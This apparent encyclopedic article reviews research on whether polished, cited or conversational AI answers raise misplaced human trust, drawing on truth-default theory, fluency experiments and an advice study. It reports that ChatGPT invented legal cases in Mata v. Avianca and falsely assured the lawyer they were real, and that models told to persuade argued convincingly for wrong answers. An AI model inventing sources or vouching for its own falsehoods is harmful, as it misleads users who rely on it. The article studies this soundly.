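# Why richer and more fluent AI outputs may increase misplaced human trust

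## What it means for trust in AI output to be misplaced

A person's trust in an AI answer is misplaced when it is higher than the answer's accuracy warrants, or when it does not fall when the answer is wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in ordinary prose. Many assistants now add reasons, references, charts and a speaking voice, but they also make mistakes. Researchers in psychology, communication and human–computer interaction have asked whether good presentation itself produces misplaced trust by making people less inclined to check.

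Suppose a tenant asks an AI assistant how much notice a contract requires. The contract says 60 days, but the assistant answers 30. It could give only the number, or it could write a polished paragraph stating that either party may end the agreement with 30 days' written notice and should send the letter by a traceable method. It could give reasons and cite clause 14.2 as the source of the 30-day period. Or it could speak the answer in a pleasant voice while the screen shows a chart of the remaining weeks with the last day marked in red.

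The error stays the same, but the reader has different information to judge it by. The polished paragraph adds nothing that bears on whether 30 is right. Neither does the chart, which the assistant drew from the wrong figure, though it may look like a second piece of evidence. The clause number lets the tenant check the answer, and anyone who looks up clause 14.2 will find 60 there and can correct the error in half a minute. If the tenant doesn't look it up, the answer seems better founded than the bare figure but is just as wrong.

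### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a source will be right or helpful when one cannot be sure, whereas reliance is the behaviour of using or following what the source says. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people also rely on a system to save time, reduce their workload or find out what it can do. A tenant with an hour left before a deadline may act on the 30-day answer while doubting it. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a trust questionnaire what people did with an answer, and they cannot reliably judge how much people believed it from what they did.

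Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues use overreliance somewhat more broadly, to include handing over a decision one should have kept. Neither term has to imply blame. If an assistant is right 99 times in 100 and each check takes a day, accepting everything may be sensible, even though it results in overreliance the one time the assistant is wrong. Both errors need counting, because a warning that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones.

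Scrutiny is any act of testing an output, whether or not it succeeds, such as asking for grounds, looking at a source, recomputing or disputing. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied records of real chatbot conversations and divided scrutiny into checking, such as asking where a deadline comes from, and challenging, such as replying that the official notice gives another date. The records don't capture users who open the notice in another window. People can also trust a source and still check it, as accountants do every day.

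### Calibration and discrimination

People's trust in AI outputs can match the outputs' accuracy on average and still be useless for finding errors. Calibration is how closely people's confidence in outputs matches how often those outputs are right, while discrimination is the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a reader, Ruth, is 80% confident in every one. She is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she is as confident in the 20 wrong answers as in the 80 right ones. If she has time to check only 20 answers, she has to pick them at random, so she can expect to catch 4 errors (20 × 0.2) and miss the other 16.

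Omar reads the same 100 answers and sorts them. He is 95% confident in 80 of them and gives each of the other 20 only a 20% chance of being right. Suppose he is also calibrated, so 0.95 × 80 = 76 of the answers he believes are right, and 0.2 × 20 = 4 of the answers he doubts are right. That makes 80 right answers, as before, and his average confidence is 80%, the same as Ruth's. But when Omar uses his 20 checks on the answers he doubts, he catches 16 errors and misses only four.

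Overconfidence is a separate fault. If Omar gave the same two piles 99% and 60%, his average confidence would be about 91% in a system that is right 80% of the time. He would still know which pile to check first if he checked any of the output.

Fluency, the smoothness and polish of a text, could do damage in either of these ways. It could raise confidence in every answer, which would harm calibration. Or it could remove the clumsiness that used to mark bad answers, leaving someone as perceptive as Omar no better than Ruth at spotting them. An experiment that finds only higher average trust in the fluent version doesn't show which of these happened. If people had trusted the system too little before, the increase would be an improvement.

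### What "richer and more fluent" runs together

"Richer and more fluent" covers at least seven features: polish, length, confident wording, conversational tone, modality (text, voice, picture or video), explanation and citation. Ibrahim and colleagues list several of these among the possible causes of overreliance on language models, and they group citations, structured answers, assertive phrasing and a confident tone as imitation of an expert. This grouping seems to be a fair description of the impression on a reader, but it is too coarse for an experiment because the features differ in how much they help a reader check the output.

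| Feature | What it may do besides impress |
|---|---|
| Polish | Very little, though a clear sentence can make a mistake easier to spot |
| Length | Adds claims, each of which may be wrong, and uses up the time for checking them |
| Confident wording | Helps the reader if the wording is firmer where the answer is more likely to be right |
| Conversational tone | Makes a follow-up question easy to ask, and perhaps an objection awkward to raise |
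| Modality | Speech passes without a chance to reread; a chart may expose an absurd number |
| Explanation | Lays out the steps, so that a faulty one is open to view |
| Citation | Names a place where the reader can look |

A study that compares a bare answer with a rich one changes several features at once, so it can't show which of them mattered. A finding of no difference would be just as hard to interpret, because citations might reduce overreliance among people who open them and increase it among people who take their presence as proof, leaving an average effect near zero.

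A single row of the table can include both language that suggests a source and a source that the reader can inspect, which Biswas and Lin treat separately. For example, "according to the agency's official notice" invokes an authority without letting the reader see the notice, as a link would. In the contract example, "under the termination provisions" would sound much like "clause 14.2" but would make the claim much harder for the tenant to check. Even a link or a clause number does not guarantee that the source supports the claim, as the tenant will find on reading the clause.

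### The argument

The case for expecting better presentation to increase misplaced trust has four premises:

1. People accept messages unless something triggers doubt.
2. Fluency and richness remove triggers and add signs of credibility.
3. In AI output, fluency and richness track correctness poorly.
4. Checking therefore falls where errors remain, even among overseers, the people whose job is to judge, approve or correct what an AI system produces.

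Premise 1 is the central claim of truth-default theory, an account of how people judge one another's honesty. Premise 2 draws on research into processing fluency, which is how easy something feels to take in. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* gives a philosophical argument for premise 3. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, so style is a fair sign of knowledge in people, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge. Measurement is needed to find out how weak the link between style and knowledge has become in practice.

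Calling this trust "misplaced" depends on premise 3. Without that premise, the argument shows only that people trust good writing, which would be sensible if well-written answers, including a machine's, were more likely to be correct.

Premise 4 follows partly from the other three premises, but it also makes a further claim. A contract lawyer who routinely looks up every clause does not wait for a trigger, so fluency has no trigger to remove. The claim that fluency weakens such people's checking needs separate evidence. It also matters which answers people stop checking, because they would save time and lose nothing if they stopped checking only the correct ones.

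### ELIZA and automation bias

People have worried about the credibility of machine output since the first chatbot, ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In its best-known form, ELIZA played a psychotherapist. It searched the user's typed sentence for keywords and turned the sentence into a question or an invitation to go on. Weizenbaum (1966), in *A Computer Program for the Study of Natural Language Communication*, reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He wanted research on the credibility of machine output because people increasingly based important decisions on it.

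In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. He added that the program kept up the illusion of understanding by concealing its misunderstandings, which is close to premise 2. By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, 2024).

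The story supports much less than that, since a person can ask for privacy without believing anything false. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum built the program as a platform for experiments on how people interpret machines but never used it that way, so the anecdotes have no measurements behind them. ELIZA's replies were also short typed lines without reasons or sources, and users supplied most of the understanding themselves, as Weizenbaum said at the time. Their reactions are therefore more relevant to premise 1 than to premise 2.

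Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence. Researchers often extend the term to missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. Half of the 80 student volunteers had the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who flew without it did better.

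People can defer to a flight monitor of this kind even though it produces no fluent prose, so a high rate of overreliance on a chatbot does not by itself show that fluency is the cause. To show that, a study has to compare a fluent answer with a plainer one that has the same content.

### Mata v. Avianca

A frequently cited example of misplaced trust comes from Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca, which Avianca asked the court to dismiss as filed too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, and he asked ChatGPT for decisions that would extend the deadline. It made some up, and Schwartz cited them in a filing of 1 March 2023, which his colleague Peter LoDuca signed. The judge, Castel (2023), found in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* that LoDuca had read none of the cited decisions. LoDuca had checked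 the text for "a flow" and large grammatical errors.

Schwartz later explained that the cases had "various indicia of reliability": captions, the names of judges from the correct locations, detailed facts, and legal analysis that sounded authentic. At some point he also tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, the source of the error, whether they were real. It replied that they were and that he could find them in the main legal databases. Magnus notes that ChatGPT had no way to consult those databases at the time.

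Other facts fit less well. Schwartz had reason to doubt the cases, because he had looked for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. By his own account, he explained this away by supposing that the case was unpublished or that somebody had appealed it. Castel rejected his claim that he had kept believing in the cases until May, found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and counted Schwartz's shifting explanations against him. Schwartz was also defending himself when he testified about how the cases looked. LoDuca said that he had relied on a colleague of more than twenty-five years, so the trust he described was in a person rather than in AI output.

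An attentive reader would have had plenty of reasons to doubt the text of *Varghese*. In the version that the lawyers eventually gave the court, a claim over one man's death abruptly becomes another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish".

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to send letters to the judges falsely named as authors of the fake opinions. Avianca's lawyers had already reported, two weeks after the filing, that they could not locate most of the cases. Several of the invented cases were cited by volume and page number in the published law reports, and anyone who looked there found a different case.

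## Why people believe what they are told by default

The premise that people accept messages unless something triggers doubt comes from research on lying. Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, proposed truth-default theory to explain why people notice so few of the lies they hear. According to Levine, listeners usually assume a message is honest, without considering the question, until something makes them suspicious. He argues in IAI's *When to believe lies* that assessing every incoming claim would be too much work for anyone.

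### The default and its triggers

To test whether people believe what they hear by default, David Clare and Levine played them true and false statements, some of them implausible, and asked them to write down what they were thinking. Before anyone raised the subject of honesty, fewer than 5% mentioned it. People can only write down thoughts they notice, so the study may have missed some low-level checking.

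Levine lists five kinds of trigger for suspicion. Suppose a man selling a used car says that it has never been in an accident. The buyer may think that the seller has a motive to lie, or may find his manner shifty. The seller's story may be inconsistent, because he later mentions a repaired door. It may conflict with something the buyer can see, such as paint that doesn't match. Or a neighbour may warn the buyer about him.

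In Levine's theory, a strong enough trigger makes the buyer suspicious, so the buyer temporarily withholds belief and looks for evidence. It takes more evidence to conclude that the seller lied than to become suspicious, and a buyer who finds none eventually goes back to believing. Steven Schwartz's account of how he explained away his doubts about the *Varghese* case follows this pattern.

Levine also argues that watching a speaker's face and manner rarely exposes a lie. Most lies that people discover come out later, through a confession or evidence that contradicts the speaker. Good questions also help. When Levine and colleagues let experts question possible cheaters freely, the experts judged more than 90% correctly.

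### Why believing usually pays

Truth bias is the tendency to judge messages as honest whether or not they are. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who tried to tell lies from truths in real time without training or aids. The judges correctly classified 61% of the truths but 47% of the lies. Levine calls this difference the veracity effect, because a judge's accuracy depends on whether the message is true.

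The effect follows from the truth bias. The judges caught 47% of the lies, so they believed the other 53%. They also believed 61% of the truths, so they believed (61% + 53%) / 2 = 57% of the messages in an even mixture of truths and lies. *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars* gives the same figure for the truth bias in these data. The judges barely distinguished truths from lies, believing truths only eight percentage points more often.

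Hee Sun Park and Levine turned the veracity effect into a formula for overall accuracy:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

In Bond and DePaulo's averages, people correctly judge 61% of true messages and 47% of lies. When half the messages are true, their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% = 54%. When nine in ten are true, it rises to 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% = 59.6%, even though people are no better at telling truths from lies. Accuracy rises because more of the messages are true, and people judge true messages correctly more often.

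If 90 of 100 messages were true, someone who believed them all would be right 90% of the time. The average judge would catch about 5 of the 10 lies and wrongly disbelieve about 35 of the 90 truths. At these rates, believing everything is more accurate than judging each message when more than about 55% of messages are true. Levine holds that most people are honest most of the time and that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so in ordinary life, believing people by default leads to correct beliefs far more often than not.

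The calculation assumes that accuracy on truths and on lies stays the same when the mixture changes. It also counts every mistake equally, so a person who believes nine truths and one lie scores 90% even if that lie loses them their savings. The averages also come from an artificial setting. Experiments of this kind nearly always use equal numbers of truths and lies, a convention that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines, and the task itself makes people think about lying. Levine expects truth bias to be much stronger when nobody has asked people to judge whether a message is honest.

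The same arithmetic works for an AI assistant if "right" and "wrong" take the place of "true" and "lie".

### Rival accounts of belief

Some psychologists place belief even earlier than Levine does. *Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) drew on the philosopher Spinoza's idea that people accept a statement in the course of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards. If so, interrupting people before they can reject a statement should leave them believing it. In one experiment, people read statements about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Sometimes they were distracted as the signal appeared. As predicted, when people had been distracted, they later tended to remember false statements as true.

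Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, doubt that this shows much about ordinary communication. Participants could infer nothing useful from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so they had no reason to spend effort on it. The paper cites experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) in which the automatic acceptance disappeared for statements such as "Patrick is a good father", where learning that the statement is false tells the listener a good deal.

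Sperber and colleagues, including the psychologist Hugo Mercier, think that people filter what they hear rather well. They argue that listeners gain from communication only if speakers can't mislead them at will, so the ability to communicate must have evolved together with an ability to guard against misinformation, which they call epistemic vigilance. They compare it to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without being aware of it, and become more alert when somebody behaves oddly.

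Levine and Gilbert therefore have to explain how people who examine a message only when circumstances call for it can recognise those circumstances without already being vigilant. The buyer has to compare the seller's story with the paintwork to notice that they conflict. A defender of the default could reply that people notice some conflicts just by understanding a message, much as a wrong note stands out to someone who isn't listening for mistakes. If so, the two sides differ mainly over how much checking goes on in the background.

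*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares truth-default theory with the adaptive lie detector account, which assumes no default. On this account, people use clues in the statement itself when those clues are reliable, and otherwise rely on what they know about statements of that kind. They usually believe others because others are usually honest, and would lean towards disbelief among habitual liars. *The Source of the Truth Bias* offers another explanation, based on the last of four experiments, in which people judged a statement true when it seemed internally consistent. A wrong answer written in orderly prose could easily seem consistent and so be judged true.

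These accounts predict different reactions from a tenant whose AI assistant gives a notice period of 30 days when the contract requires 60. If Levine is right, the tenant believes the answer because nothing in it raises doubt, and a warning from someone else could change that. On Gilbert's view, the tenant believes the answer on reading it and needs extra effort to stop believing it, so a tenant in a hurry is at risk even with a warning on the screen. Epistemic vigilance implies that the tenant will compare the answer with what they know about contracts, and will hesitate to believe it if the assistant has been wrong before. On the adaptive account, belief depends on how often the tenant thinks such assistants are right.

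All of them would predict that a tenant who knows nothing about contracts, and has had only good answers from the assistant, will accept the 30 days. They differ on what a tenant who has already had several wrong answers would do.

### From lying people to mistaken machines

Levine's theory is about honesty, and most errors by AI systems are not lies. Levine defines a message as honest if it has no deceptive purpose, even if it is false. An assistant that gets a notice period wrong has been "honest" in this sense, and a tenant who trusts it is mistaken only in presuming that the answer is correct. People can separate honesty from accuracy, as they do when they ask a truthful friend for directions in a town the friend doesn't know.

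Sperber and colleagues give competence less attention because, they note, other people are mistaken no more often than we are and know things we don't, so relying on their competence, even blindly, should benefit us. They think the danger comes mainly from other people's interests. With a chatbot, the main danger may instead be a lack of competence. It usually has no stake in the length of a tenant's notice, but it may be mistaken more often than the tenant, depending on the question.

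People seem to believe a careless source more than a dishonest one. In experiments by the psychologist John Petrocelli, described in PsyPost's *new psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit*, participants rated the same statements as more truthful when they thought the source was a "bullshitter", someone who talks without regard for the truth, than when they thought it was a liar. They rated the statements as most truthful when they thought the source was an average person. The difference between bullshitter and liar remained when Petrocelli held constant how often the source made false statements. The experiments didn't involve AI, but they suggest that people believe a source somewhat more just because they think it isn't trying to deceive them.

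Two of Levine's five triggers depend on features that a chatbot lacks, since it shows no nerves and a user who asks about a contract can seldom see a motive for a false answer. The other three can still occur, because an answer may contradict itself or conflict with what the user knows, or someone may warn the user about it. Questioning a chatbot is less reliable than questioning a person. A liar knows the truth and may reveal it under good questioning, but when Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether its invented cases were real, it reassured him.

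The usual justification for believing what we are told by default is also weaker for language models. Levine argues that societies keep lying rare by forbidding it through parents, religion and law. These prohibitions do nothing to make a language model's answers accurate. How often it answers correctly depends on how its developers built it and what the user asks, and it can be much less accurate about an obscure regulation than a common one.

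A general default of belief can't explain why some people are wary of machines to begin with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands of earlier research. Studies of "algorithm aversion" found that people trusted computers less than was rational, particularly after seeing them make a mistake, while studies of "algorithm appreciation" found that people trusted them too much. People may also use a rule of thumb that machines are accurate and impartial. This "machine heuristic" would lead them to believe a machine for a different reason from the one Levine gives.

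### Advisers that were always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested what happens when an AI adviser is repeatedly wrong. In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half right. Participants then discussed five questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

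In most conditions the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. Jones and colleagues gave it an answer to defend, told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record of being right every time, half the time or never. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth it always disagreed, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

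The 123 students in Experiment 1 learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in Experiment 2 did not. In both experiments, the fifth conversation used a question on which the participant was very unsure, and the adviser was right about half the time.

Experiment 3 made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to get either a conversation or a bare hint (a single message that named an answer without giving reasons).

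| Fifth question | Adviser's record | Switched, with feedback | Switched, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure, conversation | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| | Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct, conversation | Always right | 67% | 38% |
| | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |
| Participant sure and correct, bare hint | Always right | 25% | 19% |
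| | Always wrong | 6% | 16% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. After advice from the always-wrong model, 48% of participants abandoned a correct answer that they had been almost certain of, against 38% for the model that had been right four times. That difference is small enough to be chance. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3% of people so sure of an answer would have switched by chance.

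With feedback, people learned to discount the always-wrong model, following it only 21% of the time in Experiment 3, which was not reliably more than chance. When they were unsure of the answer, however, they still followed it 61% of the time after seeing it get all four previous questions wrong. These same participants rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7 on average. Each question had only two options, so anyone who expected a fifth error could have picked the other one.

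Feedback also increased overreliance. Everyone in Experiment 3 who switched on the fifth question gave up a right answer for a wrong one. When feedback had confirmed the previously helpful model's good record, 67% of people followed it, compared with 38% when they had no feedback. Feedback brought people's trust into line with the model's past accuracy, which improved calibration in one sense, but it did not help them see that this particular answer was wrong.

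Reliance mostly started high and fell when people saw evidence of error. In Experiment 1, in conversations where the adviser disagreed, the always-wrong model's success fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth, and the half-right model's fell from 77% to 54%. In Experiment 2, where nobody learned the correct answers, there was no systematic change. A good record may also add some trust. In Experiment 4, the helpful model's success rose from 83% on first disagreements to 90% in the fifth conversation, but this rise could be due to chance. In a comparison that matched the share of true answers, success rose from 74% to 90%, but the effect weakened under a different set of controls.

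### Human advisers and bare hints

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using American adults recruited online, all of whom got feedback. Across conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's answer 65% of the time. The gap was wider (83% against 50%) in first conversations where the adviser disagreed, before either kind of adviser had a track record. By the fifth conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded 90% of people, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. The same difference in track record hardly mattered for human advisers (51% against 45%).

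The human advisers were other participants, who had to argue for an assigned answer they often knew little about. About half the time, they had chosen a different answer themselves. Even when their side was correct, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One person defended a true answer by saying that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would fare against a knowledgeable friend.

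GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans. Either difference could have made it more persuasive, as could its greater knowledge or smoother prose, but Jones and colleagues did not vary fluency separately. They also did not tell participants whether the adviser was human, though 94% of those who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI. Participants with a human adviser were about equally likely to be persuaded whether they thought the adviser was a person or an AI, which suggests that the content and manner of the messages mattered more than who participants believed was sending them.

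The bare hints in Experiment 3 come closer to a test of richness. On the fifth question, conversations persuaded 42% of participants and hints persuaded 17%, even though both recommended the same wrong answers. The effect on overreliance is large, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the reasons, length, friendly manner and chance to reply that a conversation adds. The adviser's record affected hints and conversations to a similar degree. Jones and colleagues infer that people may have learned how reliable the adviser's answers were, much as they would with any other clue, without forming a relationship of trust in conversation.

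### Whether true answers had an advantage

If people filter messages well, an adviser should persuade them of true answers more easily than false ones. In Experiments 1 and 2, this didn't happen on the fifth question, where participants were unsure. In Experiment 1, the model succeeded slightly more often when it argued for the false answer (82% versus 76%), but that difference could easily be due to chance.

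People who already felt sure were better at telling true claims from false ones. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record couldn't distort the comparison. They estimated that arguing for the truth gave a language model an advantage of about 1 percentage point when the participant was 50% confident and about 17 points at 90%. Part of the overall advantage arose because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position when challenged, especially on a few questions where the false answer was hard to defend. But the link with confidence remained when the researchers left those conversations out.

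Conversation seems to have helped people tell true answers from false ones, which suggests that richer output does not only mislead. In the first four rounds of Experiment 3, when people got no feedback and their adviser disagreed with them, true answers persuaded them in 81% of conversations and false answers in 48%. With bare hints, the figures were 25% and 32%, so true answers had no advantage. In conversation, the model had to give reasons, and people could notice when those reasons were bad. Even so, false answers persuaded people more often in conversation than as hints.

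This protection applies to few of the questions people are likely to ask a chatbot. Participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their original answers, and 45% of those answers were wrong. The truth also had a smaller advantage with GPT-5 (78% against 63%) than with human advisers (65% against 33%). However, the experiment was too small to show that this difference was real.

### Default belief or reasonable expectation

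The high starting point and the weak effect of repeated errors fit Levine's theory fairly well, but some of the triggers were present. The instructions said that the adviser might not always be correct and asked participants to think critically. The always-wrong model also contradicted answers that participants were sure of. If these were triggers, many participants trusted the adviser despite them.

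The results are harder to reconcile with epistemic vigilance, though they don't refute it. Without feedback, people resisted some of the false claims in the early conversations, as vigilant listeners should. Yet on the fifth question they were as ready to follow the adviser as people whose adviser had been right throughout. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

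Earlier experiments had found that people could learn an adviser's quality without feedback. In one, participants guessed the dates of historical events and received another person's guess as advice. Anyone who knows roughly which century the US constitution was signed in can tell that an adviser who answers 1450 is unreliable. There is no such clue when the adviser chooses between two answers, and a model that can explain its answer in conversation may make even an odd answer sound reasonable. The failure to learn may therefore depend partly on the type of question.

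High initial reliance could also come from what people already expect of the adviser, rather than from a default. Participants got about half of the questions wrong by themselves, while the models could usually have answered them correctly if Jones and colleagues had let them. Someone who knew that language models are good at physics puzzles would therefore have been sensible to defer at first. This is how the adaptive lie detector account would explain the result, along with why the model started so far ahead of the human advisers. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary people's expectations of the adviser before the first conversation.

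The advisers were also trying to deceive, unlike an assistant that makes an ordinary mistake. An accidental error might come with weaker arguments, or it might persuade more people because the model isn't arguing for an assigned position. Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. People with money at stake, or months of experience with one assistant, may behave differently.

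In the first three experiments, participants who scored higher on a scale of how much they enjoy effortful thinking gave way to the adviser less often, by about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation. People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate at the start, but they were no better at resisting the adviser.

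## How easy reading makes a statement seem true

Psychologists have isolated the effect of easy reading by making a short statement easier or harder to take in without changing its meaning. People tend to believe the easier version slightly more. These experiments, most of which predate chatbots, are much simpler than the study by Jones and colleagues, which did not test whether smoother prose helped GPT-5 persuade people.

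### From ease to belief

Readers notice how easy a statement is to take in, which is called its processing fluency. Schwarz et al. (2021), in *Metacognitive experiences as information*, review several decades of research on how people use this feeling. A statement can feel easy because the print is clear, the wording is plain, the reader has seen the claim before, or the claim fits what the reader already knows. All of these feel much the same. Readers usually notice the ease but not its cause, and treat it as a clue to whatever question they are trying to answer. If they are wondering whether they have seen a statement before, they take ease as a sign that they have. When they judge whether it is true, ease makes it seem familiar or consistent with other things they know, and therefore probably true.

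Suppose the tenant reads that either party may end the agreement with 30 days' written notice. The sentence is easy to read because it is well written and resembles other sentences about contracts. The tenant may take that ease as a sign that 30 days is right, although the sentence would be just as easy to read if it said 60 days.

Ease of reading is often a reasonable clue that a statement is true. People take longer to read a sentence that contradicts what they believe, and they find a story with internal contradictions harder to follow. In those cases the difficulty comes from the content, so it is evidence about the content. Ease or difficulty misleads readers when it comes from something unrelated to the claim, such as the font.

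According to Schwarz et al., people judge a claim by asking some of five questions: whether it fits with other things they know, whether it is coherent, whether its source is credible, whether other people believe it, and whether there is evidence for it. They can answer each question by examining the details or by relying on intuition, and ease of reading pushes the intuitive answer to all five towards yes. A fluent claim can therefore seem to have several things in its favour when the reader has noticed only that it is easy to read.

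People rely more on how easy something feels when they are short of time, distracted or not very interested, and more on content when the topic matters to them personally. Much of the evidence comes from studies of how easily people recall examples, so it may not apply directly to reading. Ease can also indirectly influence the conclusions of careful thinkers, who sometimes use it to decide how confident to be in their own thoughts.

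Familiar wording is one source of ease that is particularly relevant to language models. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) found that people were more likely to believe a claim made up of phrases that often occur together, even when the claim was new to them. A language model learns to write by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it probably produces many such phrases, in wrong answers as well as right ones. This is an inference, since the experiment did not use AI text.

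### Repetition, colour and rhyme

The oldest of these experiments made statements easier to take in by repeating them. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave students lists of 60 plausible trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared on every list and the rest were new each time. The students rated from 1 to 7 how sure they were that each statement was true. Their average rating for the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings for the new ones stayed level.

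Later researchers found the effect when the first reading and the judgement were anywhere from minutes to months apart. Schwarz et al. also describe experiments in which repetition made people more willing to accept that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, even if they knew that the Pacific is larger. In another experiment, some people learned that crocodiles sleep with their eyes closed. When tested immediately, they were less likely than others to accept that crocodiles sleep with their eyes open, but a week later they were more likely to accept it. They had apparently forgotten the detail but still felt that they had heard something about sleeping crocodiles.

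Repetition does not isolate the effect of easy reading, because people may also believe a repeated claim for a more sensible reason, such as assuming that two people hold it. Reber and Schwarz (1999) avoided this problem in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* by changing only the colour of the text, which has no bearing on whether a statement is true. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements on a white screen, all of the form "Osorno is in Chile", some about well-known cities and some about obscure ones. Blue and red text was easy to read, while green, yellow and light blue text was somewhat harder. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as expected by chance, and the easy-to-read ones more often than that.

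The colour effect in Reber and Schwarz's study was small, at *d* = 0.13, where *d* is the number of standard deviations between two averages. In a meta-analysis of 70 studies, Dechêne and colleagues (2010) found a larger effect for repetition, at *d* = 0.49. If two sets of belief ratings follow bell curves of the same width, a rating picked at random from the higher set is higher than one from the lower set about 54% of the time when *d* = 0.13, and about 64% of the time when *d* = 0.49. With no difference between the sets, the figure would be 50%. An effect as small as the colour effect might tip an undecided reader, but it is unlikely to move one who has good grounds for an opinion.

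Rhyme is closer to prose style than colour is, because it changes the wording itself. For *The Keats heuristic*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (1999) collected 30 unfamiliar rhyming sayings and wrote two non-rhyming versions of each. "Woes unite foes", for example, became "Misfortunes unite foes" and "Woes unite enemies". Sixty students read one version of each saying and rated how accurately it described human behaviour, from 1 to 9. The rhyming versions averaged 6.38, and the two non-rhyming versions averaged 5.15 and 5.33. All 60 students said no when asked whether rhyming sayings are more accurate than others.

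It is less clear that ease caused this. The students also rated how easily they understood each saying, and rhyme made no reliable difference (7.06 for the rhyming versions, 6.83 and 7.11 for the others). In 1999, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh proposed that people follow a rule of thumb that beautiful statements are true. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)* (2000), they attributed the effect to processing fluency instead. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* explains that a reader who has just seen "measure" recognises "treasure" faster than "riches", which could make rhymes easier to process. The difference might be too small to show up when people rate how easily they understood a sentence. The two explanations make different predictions about elegant prose that is hard to follow, which should seem more credible if beauty causes the effect and less credible if ease does.

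Some fluency effects have also depended on the materials used. In a well-known experiment, people judged food additives to be riskier when their names were hard to pronounce. Bahník and Vranka (2017) replicated this with the original names but not with new ones. Schwarz et al. reply that familiarity has causes other than ease, and that some of the new names were names of real medicines with a typo added, which might still have looked familiar. That may be right, but it also means that a given improvement in readability won't necessarily make a text more believable.

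### When people know where the ease comes from

If people believe fluent statements because they misjudge why the statements are easy to read, they should stop doing so once they know the real reason. Several experiments support this prediction. When people realised that a font made a text hard to read, the difficulty no longer affected their judgements and choices. In *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested the same idea with rhyme. When they cautioned participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning, the rhyming versions had a smaller advantage.

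A general warning is less effective. When Jalbert and colleagues told people that some of the claims they were about to see would be false, the warning reduced the effect of repetition but didn't remove it. The same warning had no detectable effect when people received it after reading the claims. Most chatbot users know that these systems write well and make mistakes, but that may not be enough. To discount how easy a particular sentence is to read, they would have to recognize, while reading it, that the ease comes from its style.

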